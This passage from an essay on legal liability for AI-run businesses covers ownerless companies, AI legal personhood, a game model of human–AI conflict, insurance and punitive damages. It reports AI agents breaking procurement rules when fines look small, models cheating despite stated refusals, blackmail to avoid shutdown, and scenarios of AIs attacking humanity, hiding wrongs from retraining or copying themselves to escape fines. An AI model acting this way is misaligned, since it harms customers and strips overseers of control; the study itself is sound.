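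Having no owner might even increase the money available to the customers. An owner would probably have taken out profits each year. If the ownerless company had instead kept $500,000 a year for two years, it would have $2 million when the customers sued. But the software might have spent the money, or the operating agreement might have required the company to pay it to the founder.

Without an owner, the customers would lose their best defendant after the company itself, because they could no longer try to pierce the corporate veil and hold the owner personally liable. They could still sue a founder who had left two years earlier, but they would have to find the founder and argue that it was careless to leave an AI agent to buy food unsupervised. A jury might well accept that argument.

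Criminal liability would be harder to establish. The supermarket president in *United States v. Park* was guilty because he had the power to prevent the violation. A founder who has given up all power over the company could argue that they no longer had that power when the ingredient arrived. Prosecutors might answer that giving up the power was itself the offence, but the Court in *Park* did not decide that.

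People might also keep falling ill for longer. An owner who heard about the first cases could switch off the AI agent and call the shops that afternoon. The ownerless company would recall the food only if the AI agent decided to or a public authority ordered it. The registered agent would pass on the order, and the lawyer on retainer would have authority only to defend lawsuits.

Under the Argentine draft the government first sent to Congress, the customers could have contacted a legal representative, but the promoter's unlimited liability probably would not have covered the contamination. Bullrich's amendment would add somebody responsible for controlling the system. If the law made that party liable for the agent's decisions, the customers could recover some of the missing $9 million from a human with savings or insurance, but only $1,000 from another company with $1,000 in the bank.

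## The view that an AI could itself own property and be held liable

The money in an ownerless company belongs to the company, not to the AI agent that runs it. A more radical proposal would make the AI system itself the legal person, so that it would hold the bank account, sign contracts in its own name and pay damages when it did harm. Supporters hope this would change how AI systems behave as well as who appears in court, because the systems would have property to lose.

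### From an AI trustee to "electronic persons"

In 1992, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds property for other people's benefit. A program that chose a trust's investments and made its payments might one day leave the human trustee with nothing to do but sign papers. To the objection that a program could not compensate the beneficiaries if it breached its duties, Solum replied that it could be insured. Insurance would give the beneficiaries someone to claim from, but it would do little to deter the program from carelessness, since the insurer would be paying.

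In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would have to compensate for any damage they caused. A group of experts responded with an open letter calling the idea ethically and legally inappropriate. The Commission never proposed such a law. In October 2020 Parliament dropped the idea, saying in new recommendations on AI liability that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them.

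*Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers whether AI systems should have legal personality but does not recommend an answer. It says that legal personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and even give AI systems an incentive to avoid harm. But it also says that developers could use AI systems to shield themselves from liability, and that it would be complicated to let AI systems hold enough money to be worth suing. The same protection from liability that would encourage developers would hurt victims, so it counts in favour of legal personality only if someone else compensates them.

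The Law Commission doubts that any current AI system is advanced enough for legal personhood. Scholars have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as possible tests, and a spam filter would presumably fail all of them. Even with an agreed test, courts would face hard questions, such as whether to judge an AI system's care by what a reasonable professional would have done if the system is better than a human professional at some parts of the job and worse at others.

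### What an AI would have to lose

The most developed argument for letting AI systems own property is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* by Salib and Goldstein (2026), who both also helped design the A-corp. They write about future AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners', and they worry mainly about a catastrophic conflict between such systems and humanity. But their argument about penalties also applies to ordinary business.

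The argument for this view begins with why the law can't deter an AI that owns nothing by threatening it. A fine would take nothing from the AI, and a threat to delete it would do little more, because its developer already plans to replace it with a version that serves the company better.

Supporters of this view would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries to themselves or their property. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could spend on its own goals. If the AI broke the law, a court could then take away some of that computing time, and more for a worse offence. The court could also bar the AI from a line of business, as a dishonest lawyer can lose their licence.

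Letting an AI own the business would remove one weakness of the A-corp, whose human owner can withdraw the money that the AI manager is supposed to protect. The AI itself would be the residual claimant, entitled to whatever is left after the business has paid its debts.

### The game behind the argument

Salib and Goldstein use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. The numbers assigned to each outcome are invented, and only their ranking matters.

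| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

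In the model, promising not to delete the AI can bring peace, but that peace is fragile. Humans still make the AI work for them but treat it less badly, which gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by attacking, which would bring it 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because humans would need at least 3,000 and the AI at least 1,000. The AI might also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

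Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In the model, the buyer and seller each get 3 from a sale if both keep their word. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither side risks a sale. If contracts are enforceable, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the deal. An attack brings 5,000 but ends the game, while sales can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001.

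Small contracts can work because a court can enforce each one, but a single contract not to attack would not work, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each sale is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006), so trading never beats a successful attack. At one sale a day, 0.06% comes to about 20% a year. An AI would be near that limit if it saw a one-in-five chance each year of humans cancelling its rights. The problem almost disappears if the AI makes a thousand sales a day.

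Mutual attack remains a stable outcome even in the version with trade. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Legal rights would therefore also have to signal that humans intend to keep trading.

### What the game assumes

The payoffs are based on the assumptions that attacking is easier than defending, that a successful attacker gains control of the loser's resources, and that a fight in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided one. The AI must have goals that conflict with ours, be able to anticipate what we will do, and be strong enough to have some chance of winning but weak enough to risk losing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other starting payoffs are possible and that some of their conclusions depend on the ones they chose.

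Trade must also have no known end, and humans must continue to have something to sell. The second condition seems doubtful if AI systems become better than people at every job. The reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to hire someone who is worse at a task than you are. Suppose a tax lawyer, Alice, earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in fees. An accountant, Betty, needs an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her.

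An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans do not need chips to live. But if the AI is short of energy, which humans do need, it might do better to take the energy and let the humans starve. The safety of the arrangement could therefore depend on which resource the AI lacks.

Salib and Goldstein consider today's AI systems too weak for any of this to matter, because humans can switch them off. They think giving such systems rights would do little good or harm. But they would rather grant rights too early than too late, because people may not notice exactly when AI systems become dangerous. For an AI agent that buys flour in 2026, their case depends on deterrence, which experiments can test.

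### A legal identity, or duties without rights

The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose resemble a company's. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) examines the larger step of recognising an AI as an individual. The paper distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from individuals, such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they are. In international law, this recognition is called "legal identity". In most states it automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life and to due process, freedom from slavery, and freedom of conscience and speech.

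One argument is based on the coherence of law, meaning that its rules should make sense together. The law treats every AI system as an object, but some future systems may act so much like people that treating them as objects leads to contradictory rulings. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free, none of which the law allows with an object. Creating a company for the robot would not quite solve this, because the company would be the legal person and the robot would still be an object. Similarly, on this analysis, the legal person in the case of New Zealand's river is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, not the water itself.

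Alexander and colleagues would consider legal identity only for AI systems that are advanced enough and clearly distinct from one another, and they think the law can probably handle today's liability cases without it. Legal identity would bring many rights that are unnecessary for business liability, since nobody needs them to collect a debt. If an AI had a right to life, its developer could not simply switch it off after it poisoned customers, and if it also had freedom from slavery, nobody could own it or make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein's narrower set of rights avoids most of these problems.

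*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, instead proposes that the law should place duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights, and that developers should train them to obey the law. An AI agent trained this way would refuse an illegal order even if the fine were trivial and nobody would ever find out. It would not need to own property, because its obedience would not depend on the threat of losing it. A human or a company would still have to pay for any harm.

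Salib and Goldstein say their own proposal goes further because it adds external incentives to whatever training achieves. Training is the better tool if developers can make an AI care about the law for its own sake. If training fails, an AI that cares only about its own goals might still obey the law to protect its property.

### Testing whether a penalty changes the choice

A legal sanction could affect an AI in three ways. The AI might consider the expected penalty when it decides what to do, its developer might retrain it after it does wrong, or it might lose money or computing power it needs. Researchers have tested the effect of expected penalties most directly.

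*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve AI models on a task much like the food company's choice of supplier. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose one of five suppliers of printer toner. A state environmental regulation required suppliers to hold a certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so following the rule cost at least $2,400 more. The uncertified suppliers also delivered sooner and had better quality ratings.

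The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what they told the model about enforcement. Some instructions mentioned no fine, while others described a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, or a $7,200 fine with a likely one. Each model was tested 25 times on every combination. A firm that cared only about money would break the rule under the smallest fine, because obeying also cost $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, but it would obey under the largest.

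When the instructions described the regulation in neutral words, mentioning the smallest fine made half the models less likely to follow it than mentioning no fine at all. Five of them showed large drops in how often they chose a certified supplier:

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small fine, unlikely audit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% |
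| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. With only 25 runs for each combination, a single percentage could be off by about ten points either way, but most of these drops are much larger.

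Large fines did work on some models. When the instructions said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash chose one every time if no fine was mentioned, 34% of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. This is good evidence that a model can weigh a penalty. Reading that another company had been fined also raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

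Other pressures could outweigh the fines. When a board policy told the assistants to put cost first, five models almost never chose a certified supplier, whatever the fine. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, all twelve models chose a certified supplier at most 9% of the time if the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash nearly always obeyed a rule worded as a command, whatever the instructions said about fines. This is closer to how a law-following AI would behave, although both models gave way under deadline pressure.

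In all these tests, the company would have paid the fine, not the model. The results therefore show that fining a company can influence its AI agent if the fine is large and likely enough. They support making companies liable at least as much as they support making AI systems liable. None of the twelve models was among the most capable of 2026, and stronger ones might behave differently.

A model's statements about breaking rules are also a poor guide to its behavior. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models opportunities to cheat at their tasks and found that a stated refusal to cheat did not guarantee that a model wouldn't. The paper suggests building safeguards into the system an AI agent works in, since instructions alone may not be enough. For purchasing, that might mean software that blocks payments to suppliers that lack a certificate.

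### Retraining an AI and taking its money

Retraining can change an AI's behavior even if the AI doesn't understand a threat. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with pricing programs that learn by trial and error and can end up keeping prices high together. The experimenters penalized a program during training whenever it priced above the market average. As they raised the penalty, collusion fell sharply, to nearly zero.

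This is encouraging for regulators, but it doesn't require the program to own anything. The designers applied the penalty over thousands of training steps, while a court would typically impose one fine after a long trial. A court that wanted an AI to improve would have to order the developer to retrain it, and could do so under existing forms of liability.

Retraining also fits badly with Salib and Goldstein's theory, which counts it as a human attack because it stops an AI from pursuing its goals. An AI that expected to be retrained after any serious wrong would have a reason to hide the wrong or resist. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those results suggest that some models do act on a threat to their future, though a court would want the threat to deter wrongdoing.

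Taking an AI's resources is the sanction closest to what Salib and Goldstein propose, but it has the weakest evidence. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a standard cooperation experiment in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. In one version, players can then pay to take tokens from others as punishment. This option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens among humans, but lowered them slightly among AI players, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, regardless of model size.

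How much punishment an AI player received in one round also had almost no connection with how much it gave out in the next, whereas human players often retaliate. A lack of retaliation might be welcome in a marketplace, but the lack of any gain in cooperation is a problem for the theory.

*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for AI sellers, fined them for trading without the required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 received no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650. These weaker sellers kept making the same kind of mistake despite losing about $2,280 per violation. The stronger models may have obeyed because of the fines, or because they were better at following rules in general. Repeating the test without fines and with larger ones would help to separate these explanations.

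### What short tests leave open

These experiments cannot show whether an AI has lasting goals that a loss of property would set back. In the toner test, the model's interest in saving money came from its instructions and ended with the conversation. It had no savings or future plans, whereas a human buyer who risks a fine also thinks about rent, reputation and the next job. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a society with laws, the model that plays a company also gets its goal of maximising the company's capital from its prompt.

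Models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to punishment, and may reproduce those responses. A model that obeys when the fine is large may therefore only be imitating people, which would not show that it would protect its own bank account.

A better test would let AI agents keep real money for months, give them something they could choose to spend it on, and vary the fines and the odds of detection. Researchers could then see whether agents gave up profitable violations to protect their savings, and whether they still did so after their instructions changed. If they did not, giving AI systems property would provide money to compensate victims but do little to deter harm.

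### Punishment without feeling

Critics object that punishing a machine is pointless because it feels nothing. Salib and Goldstein reply that only behaviour matters for their purposes, whether or not the AI is conscious. A fine can compensate a victim and discourage a violation without causing suffering. The law regularly fines companies, which feel nothing either.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company responds to fines when its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their bonuses or jobs. An AI that owned itself would have no such people. The reply therefore depends on showing that the AI itself changes its behaviour, and the evidence for that is mixed. The reply also would not satisfy someone who thinks a wrongdoer deserves to suffer. A family whose child dies of food poisoning might accept compensation from an AI and still feel nobody had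 been punished.

### Copies that escape the fine

An AI might be harder to hold liable than a human because it could copy itself. It might move its money to a copy before a court ruled against it, or lose everything and leave an identical copy to pursue the same goals. Existing law partly addresses the first problem, since creditors can ask a court to take back property that a debtor gave away to avoid paying. However, they would still have to find the copy and the money.

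Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce. They accept that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, owning property might no longer give it a reason to cooperate with humans. The restriction would be hard to enforce on models that anyone can download.

Legislators could instead treat all copies of a model as one legal person, so that each copy's money was available to pay the others' debts. But if one popular model ran a food company, a dental practice and ten thousand other businesses, a claim against the food company could bankrupt the dental practice. Treating every copy as a separate person would avoid that, but would again make it easy to escape liability. The A-corp was meant to solve this problem of "thick" identity. AI ownership would make the problem more pressing, since there would be no human owner to pursue when the copies could not be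 told apart.

### Whether wealth would make AI systems dangerous

An AI that can earn and keep money might use it to buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously and accept that giving AIs rights could make things worse if it delayed a conflict until an AI was too strong to lose.

Their main reply is that power alone does not make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of the world's resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect to end up with 40% on average, so both would do better under any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. Only a very powerful AI could expect to win with almost no losses and have nothing left to gain from trade.

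Under this proposal, the rights would also come with duties. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. AI systems might have to keep records of how they used their computing power and share them with regulators. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Humans could also build defences, such as a way to stop advanced chip production worldwide in an emergency.

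The reply is persuasive only if conflict is almost certain without rights, as the model assumes, because rights could then hardly make it more likely. If developers can keep AI systems under control, or train them to share human goals, letting them accumulate wealth adds a danger without removing any. Salib and Goldstein also concede that rights could be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of everyday commerce. They expect humans to withdraw them after a frightening incident, but an AI that gained power quietly might never cause one.

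The rules against gaining power would also have to be enforced against the same systems whose obedience is in doubt. A fine might deter an AI that wanted to keep its savings, but it would do much less to deter one that expected its next purchase to put it beyond the reach of any court.

### The food company with an AI owner

Suppose the law treated the food company's AI agent as a legal person, and the agent owned the business and its $1 million. It would have had more to lose by switching suppliers than an A-corp's manager. In the earlier example, an A-corp gained by switching because it saved $100,000, while the 5% chance of contamination put only its $1 million at risk.

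An AI owner would also risk its future profits. Switching suppliers would not be worthwhile if contamination would cost the AI more than $2 million in total, because a 5% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000. An AI that valued its future profits at more than $1 million would therefore have stayed with the safer supplier, and nobody would have fallen ill. But the AI would have needed to estimate the risk correctly and care about profits years away.

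If the AI switched anyway, the sick customers could sue it for the full $10 million. Unless the law gave it limited liability, the AI would owe the whole sum, like a human who trades without forming a company. A court could take its $1 million and order it to pay the rest out of future profits, which would take 18 years at $500,000 a year, without interest. An AI with such a debt would gain nothing from running the business well and would have little to lose by breaking the law again. Bankruptcy could cancel part of the debt and restore the AI's incentives, but the customers would then bear that part of the loss.

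The customers would probably sue the developer as well. The developer would argue that the AI was a separate person and made its own choice, so lawmakers would have to state that AI personhood does not reduce a developer's liability. A compensation fund could cover some of the remaining losses.

A court could also ban the AI from selling food. Nobody would go to prison, because no human had been running the business. Unless the ban covered every copy of the model, another copy could open a food company right away.

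## Who pays when the harm exceeds the company's assets

The food company's customers claim $10 million, but the company owns only $1 million. The company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court orders. This hurts the customers, and it also gives the company less reason to prevent a disaster in the first place, because it could never pay for all of the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

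In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows mathematically that someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment, since either would take everything. Such a person may take up an activity that does more harm than good, or spend too little on making it safe. Shavell's examples of harm that could exceed even a large firm's assets include mass consumption of spoiled food.

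In his model, a company spends an amount x on precautions, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that can pay for all the harm it causes minimises the same sum. But a company whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends less on precautions.

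Suppose a thorough check of the food company's new supplier, including laboratory tests and a plant visit, costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of the $10 million harm from 10% to 5%. Expected harm falls from $1 million to $500,000, so the check is worth its price. But the company has only $1 million to lose, so its own expected loss falls from $100,000 to $50,000. An AI agent that perfectly protected the company's money would skip the check, because it would cost the company $300,000 and save it only $50,000.

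The check reduces the chance of harm by 5 percentage points, so it would save the company more than its $300,000 cost only if the company had more than $6 million at stake. In general, a precaution pays for itself when the company's stake exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the reduction in the chance of harm. An equally effective check that cost $30,000 would pay for itself at a stake of $600,000, so the food company would make it. Companies with few assets therefore still take cheap precautions. But the food company would skip any equally effective check that cost between $50,000 and $500,000, even though each would prevent more expected harm than it cost.

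The threshold is lower where the law makes a company pay only if it was careless. The food company is strictly liable for contaminated food in most places, so the check only halves its chance of having to pay. If the check were a complete defence, it would save the company its whole expected loss, 10% of its stake, and would be worth its cost once the company had $3 million at stake. For this reason, Shavell finds that a negligence rule gives a company with few assets a stronger incentive to take care. Under that rule, however, the victims of a careful company get nothing.

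### What the model leaves out

The calculation ignores future profits and the risk of prosecution, both of which could make the owner more careful. It also assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only half of such outbreaks led to successful claims, the check would save even a company with unlimited money just $250,000, so the company would skip it.

The cost of the check also lowers the threshold slightly, from $6 million to $5.7 million, because a company that has already spent $300,000 on it has that much less to lose if people fall ill anyway.

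Customers can also put pressure on a company that could not pay damages. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that buyers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one. But shoppers rarely learn that a food company has changed its supplier, so this pressure would do little here.

The model also assumes that whoever decides can do the calculation and will act on the result. In the toner experiments, some AI models obeyed a rule less often when the instructions mentioned a small fine. Putting more money at stake may therefore change an AI agent's choices less predictably than the formula suggests, unless a human sets the agent's rules with that money in mind.

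### Raising the stake with capital

Legislators could respond to the problem in several ways. For the food company, the model gives these results:

| Remedy | Does the check pay? | What the customers can collect |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | $1 million |
| Minimum capital just above $6 million | Yes | About $6 million |
| $10 million of insurance; insurer can verify the check | Yes | $10 million |
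| $10 million of insurance; insurer cannot verify it | No | $10 million |
| Owner liable without limit | Only if the owner has more than $5 million elsewhere | $1 million plus what the owner has, up to $10 million |
| Developer liable for the shortfall | Yes, for the developer | $10 million |
| Punitive damages after smaller outbreaks | No | $1 million |

A minimum capital rule, like the one in Delaware's draft for the AIC, works only if the money stays in the company. If the owner could withdraw $5 million the week after registering, the company would again have only $1 million to lose.

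Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets is hard on small firms. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but would average only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant ought to be allowed to, but a $2 million asset requirement would exclude many of them. His later paper finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A firm with almost enough assets to pay for the harm is almost as careful as one with enough, so excluding it would lose a useful business and add very little safety.

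A single minimum for all AI-run companies would be a mistake for the same reason. An AI agent that sells posters online is unlikely to do $10 million of harm, and a $6 million requirement would put it out of business.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a small firm compensate its victims for $10 million in harm even if it doesn't have $10 million. An insurer that priced the policy at expected claims alone would charge $1 million to cover the whole $10 million if the company skipped the check, and $500,000 if it made the check. If the insurer could verify the check, the company would save $500,000 on its premium by spending $300,000, so it would take as much care as a company that owned $10 million.

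If the insurer could not verify whether the company ran the check, it would have to charge the same premium either way. The company would then lose even the weak incentive to run the check that it had when its own $1 million was at risk, so more customers would fall ill, though they would be compensated.

The food company would be unlikely to buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover the $9 million it could never be made to pay. A legislature would have to make the insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The company could barely afford the policy, since the check and the premium would together cost $800,000 before the insurer added anything for its expenses and profit. Shavell notes that a firm, unlike most individuals, may be able to borrow against its expected earnings to pay a premium. If nobody would lend to the food company on those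 terms, the business might not be worth its risks.

An insurer can monitor AI agents more easily than human staff in some ways. A log can show whether the agent ordered a laboratory test, and a policy can make the test a condition of cover. But it is harder to judge how well an agent assesses a doubtful safety certificate, and a software update could suddenly change how well it does so.

### What insurers do now

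American insurers have so far put more effort into excluding AI than into covering it. Many use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, changes a company's general liability policy so that it no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a company's product liability cover. The narrowest, CG 40 48, removes only personal and advertising injury.

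Either of the first two exclusions could leave the food company uninsured. Its insurer would argue that the illnesses arose out of generative AI, because an AI agent chose the supplier. The company would answer that they arose out of a contaminated ingredient. All three exclusions require a link between the harm and AI, which the narrowest, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), expresses as "arising out of". Many American courts read that phrase broadly, but they usually resolve real doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new exclusions, and as of July no leading case had settled how courts would read them.

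The insurer Berkley introduced a much wider "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect directors and officers, fiduciaries and professional firms. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI by the policyholder, and even over a failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated. A director sued for letting an AI agent choose suppliers could get nothing from such a policy.

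It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO versions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers file for permission to use them. She expected some form of AI exclusion to reach most kinds of policy, though she thought competition might lead some insurers to cover the risk for an extra charge instead. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

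A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The law firm Fenwick compares this "silent" cover to the early years of cyber insurance, when companies claimed for hacking under ordinary policies. Insurers later excluded hacking from those policies and sold separate cyber policies. AI agents now complicate those too, because an agent that misuses a password its own company gave it has not obviously broken in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers spent years defining a hack and must now reconsider that definition.

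Specialised AI cover has been slower to arrive. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject, since her company aims to supply insurers with the evidence they need to price AI risks.

Harbor, one of the newer firms, raised $10 million in October, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. The monitoring would address Shavell's worry about insurers that cannot see how much care a company takes. But one claim as large as the food company's would use up everything Harbor raised, unless other insurers shared the risk.

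Few public figures exist on the price and limits of insurance for AI agents, so nobody can say with confidence whether the food company could buy $10 million of cover for anything close to the $500,000 in the model. Making insurance compulsory now might effectively ban some businesses. That would be good where insurers refuse cover because the risk is too great, but not where they refuse because they lack data.

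A regulator could also order the food company to make the check. Shavell accepts that safety rules can work this way, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring. A company that obeyed the rule would still not have to pay for most of the remaining harm.

### Making owners or developers pay

If the food company's owner had unlimited liability and more than $5 million outside the business, the owner would expect to save money by doing the check. An owner whose only other asset was a $400,000 house would still expect to save money by skipping it, despite the risk of losing the house. Unlimited liability therefore works best against rich owners, but it also gives them a reason to leave risky businesses to people with little to lose.

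Owners also need enough control to act on the incentive. Someone who owns the whole company can insist on a check on the AI, while an investor with 1% of the shares cannot and might stop investing instead. The liability must last as long as the business does, unlike the promoter's liability in Argentina's bill.

A rich developer could cover the whole loss. If the law made it pay the $9 million that the food company could not, the supplier check would reduce the developer's expected liability by $450,000. The developer would therefore save money by paying for the check itself, or by designing the agent to refuse untested suppliers. Small firms could stay in business, but their software would cost more, and careful users might help pay for the harm careless ones cause. A developer that lets anyone download its model could not charge for the risk or see how people used the model.

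Under present law, victims can recover what a customer cannot pay from the developer only if they have their own claim against it, and people who have lost only money often have none. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines an AI agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable. Even if the developer was careless in releasing the agent, it would usually not be liable to the stranger in negligence, because there is no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cover such losses when an AI's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

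Developers can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes. The last column shows what it could expect to lose under strict liability, given that it can never pay more than $5 billion:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payment |
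|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer, at $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the safer programmes, because it might avoid liability by taking enough care. His figures support this only in part. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would adopt it and pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, which would cost $200 million, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for everyone else, since it cuts expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million.

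### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to act before a catastrophe happens. In Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill even more.

*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024) proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for. Courts would award them only if the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have made a disaster less likely. Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. It would be unable to pay for $990 billion of that harm, an expected shortfall of $99 million a year. If a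 related but smaller accident happened about once in ten years, an extra $990 million in damages each time would make the developer bear that expected cost.

American courts could not easily do this today, because they award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing an award on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to achieve his aim. But even a statute might conflict with the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, the $990 million award would be 99 times the compensation.

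A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. Weil would guard against this by making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. He accepts that the threat would be too weak if developers expected few near misses, and for that case he suggests requiring insurance coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince a cautious insurer before training or releasing the system.

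Punitive damages would do little to make the food company run the check. Suppose that a small outbreak costing $50,000 is twice as likely as the large one, and that the check halves the chance of both. To make up for the $9 million the company can't pay after a large outbreak, a court would have to add $4.5 million in punitive damages to each small one, but the company has only $1 million. Even if every small outbreak bankrupted the company, the check would save it only $150,000, half of what the check costs.

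Punitive damages would also go to the wrong people, since the victims of a small outbreak would receive far more than they lost and the victims of a large one would receive nothing extra. A law could direct the awards into a compensation fund instead. Insurers may not contribute, because the ISO filing with the AI exclusions also contained a new exclusion for punitive damages (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Without cover, a rich developer would have to pay the whole award itself, and the victims of a poor company would have even less to collect.

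### The Roman peculium

Roman law let a master set money aside for a trader who was not a legal person. An enslaved person could own nothing, but could do business with a *peculium*, a fund that the master provided and still owned. A merchant who sold grain on credit to the enslaved trader could sue the master, normally for no more than the fund was worth. The master could owe more if he had authorised the deal or profited from it.

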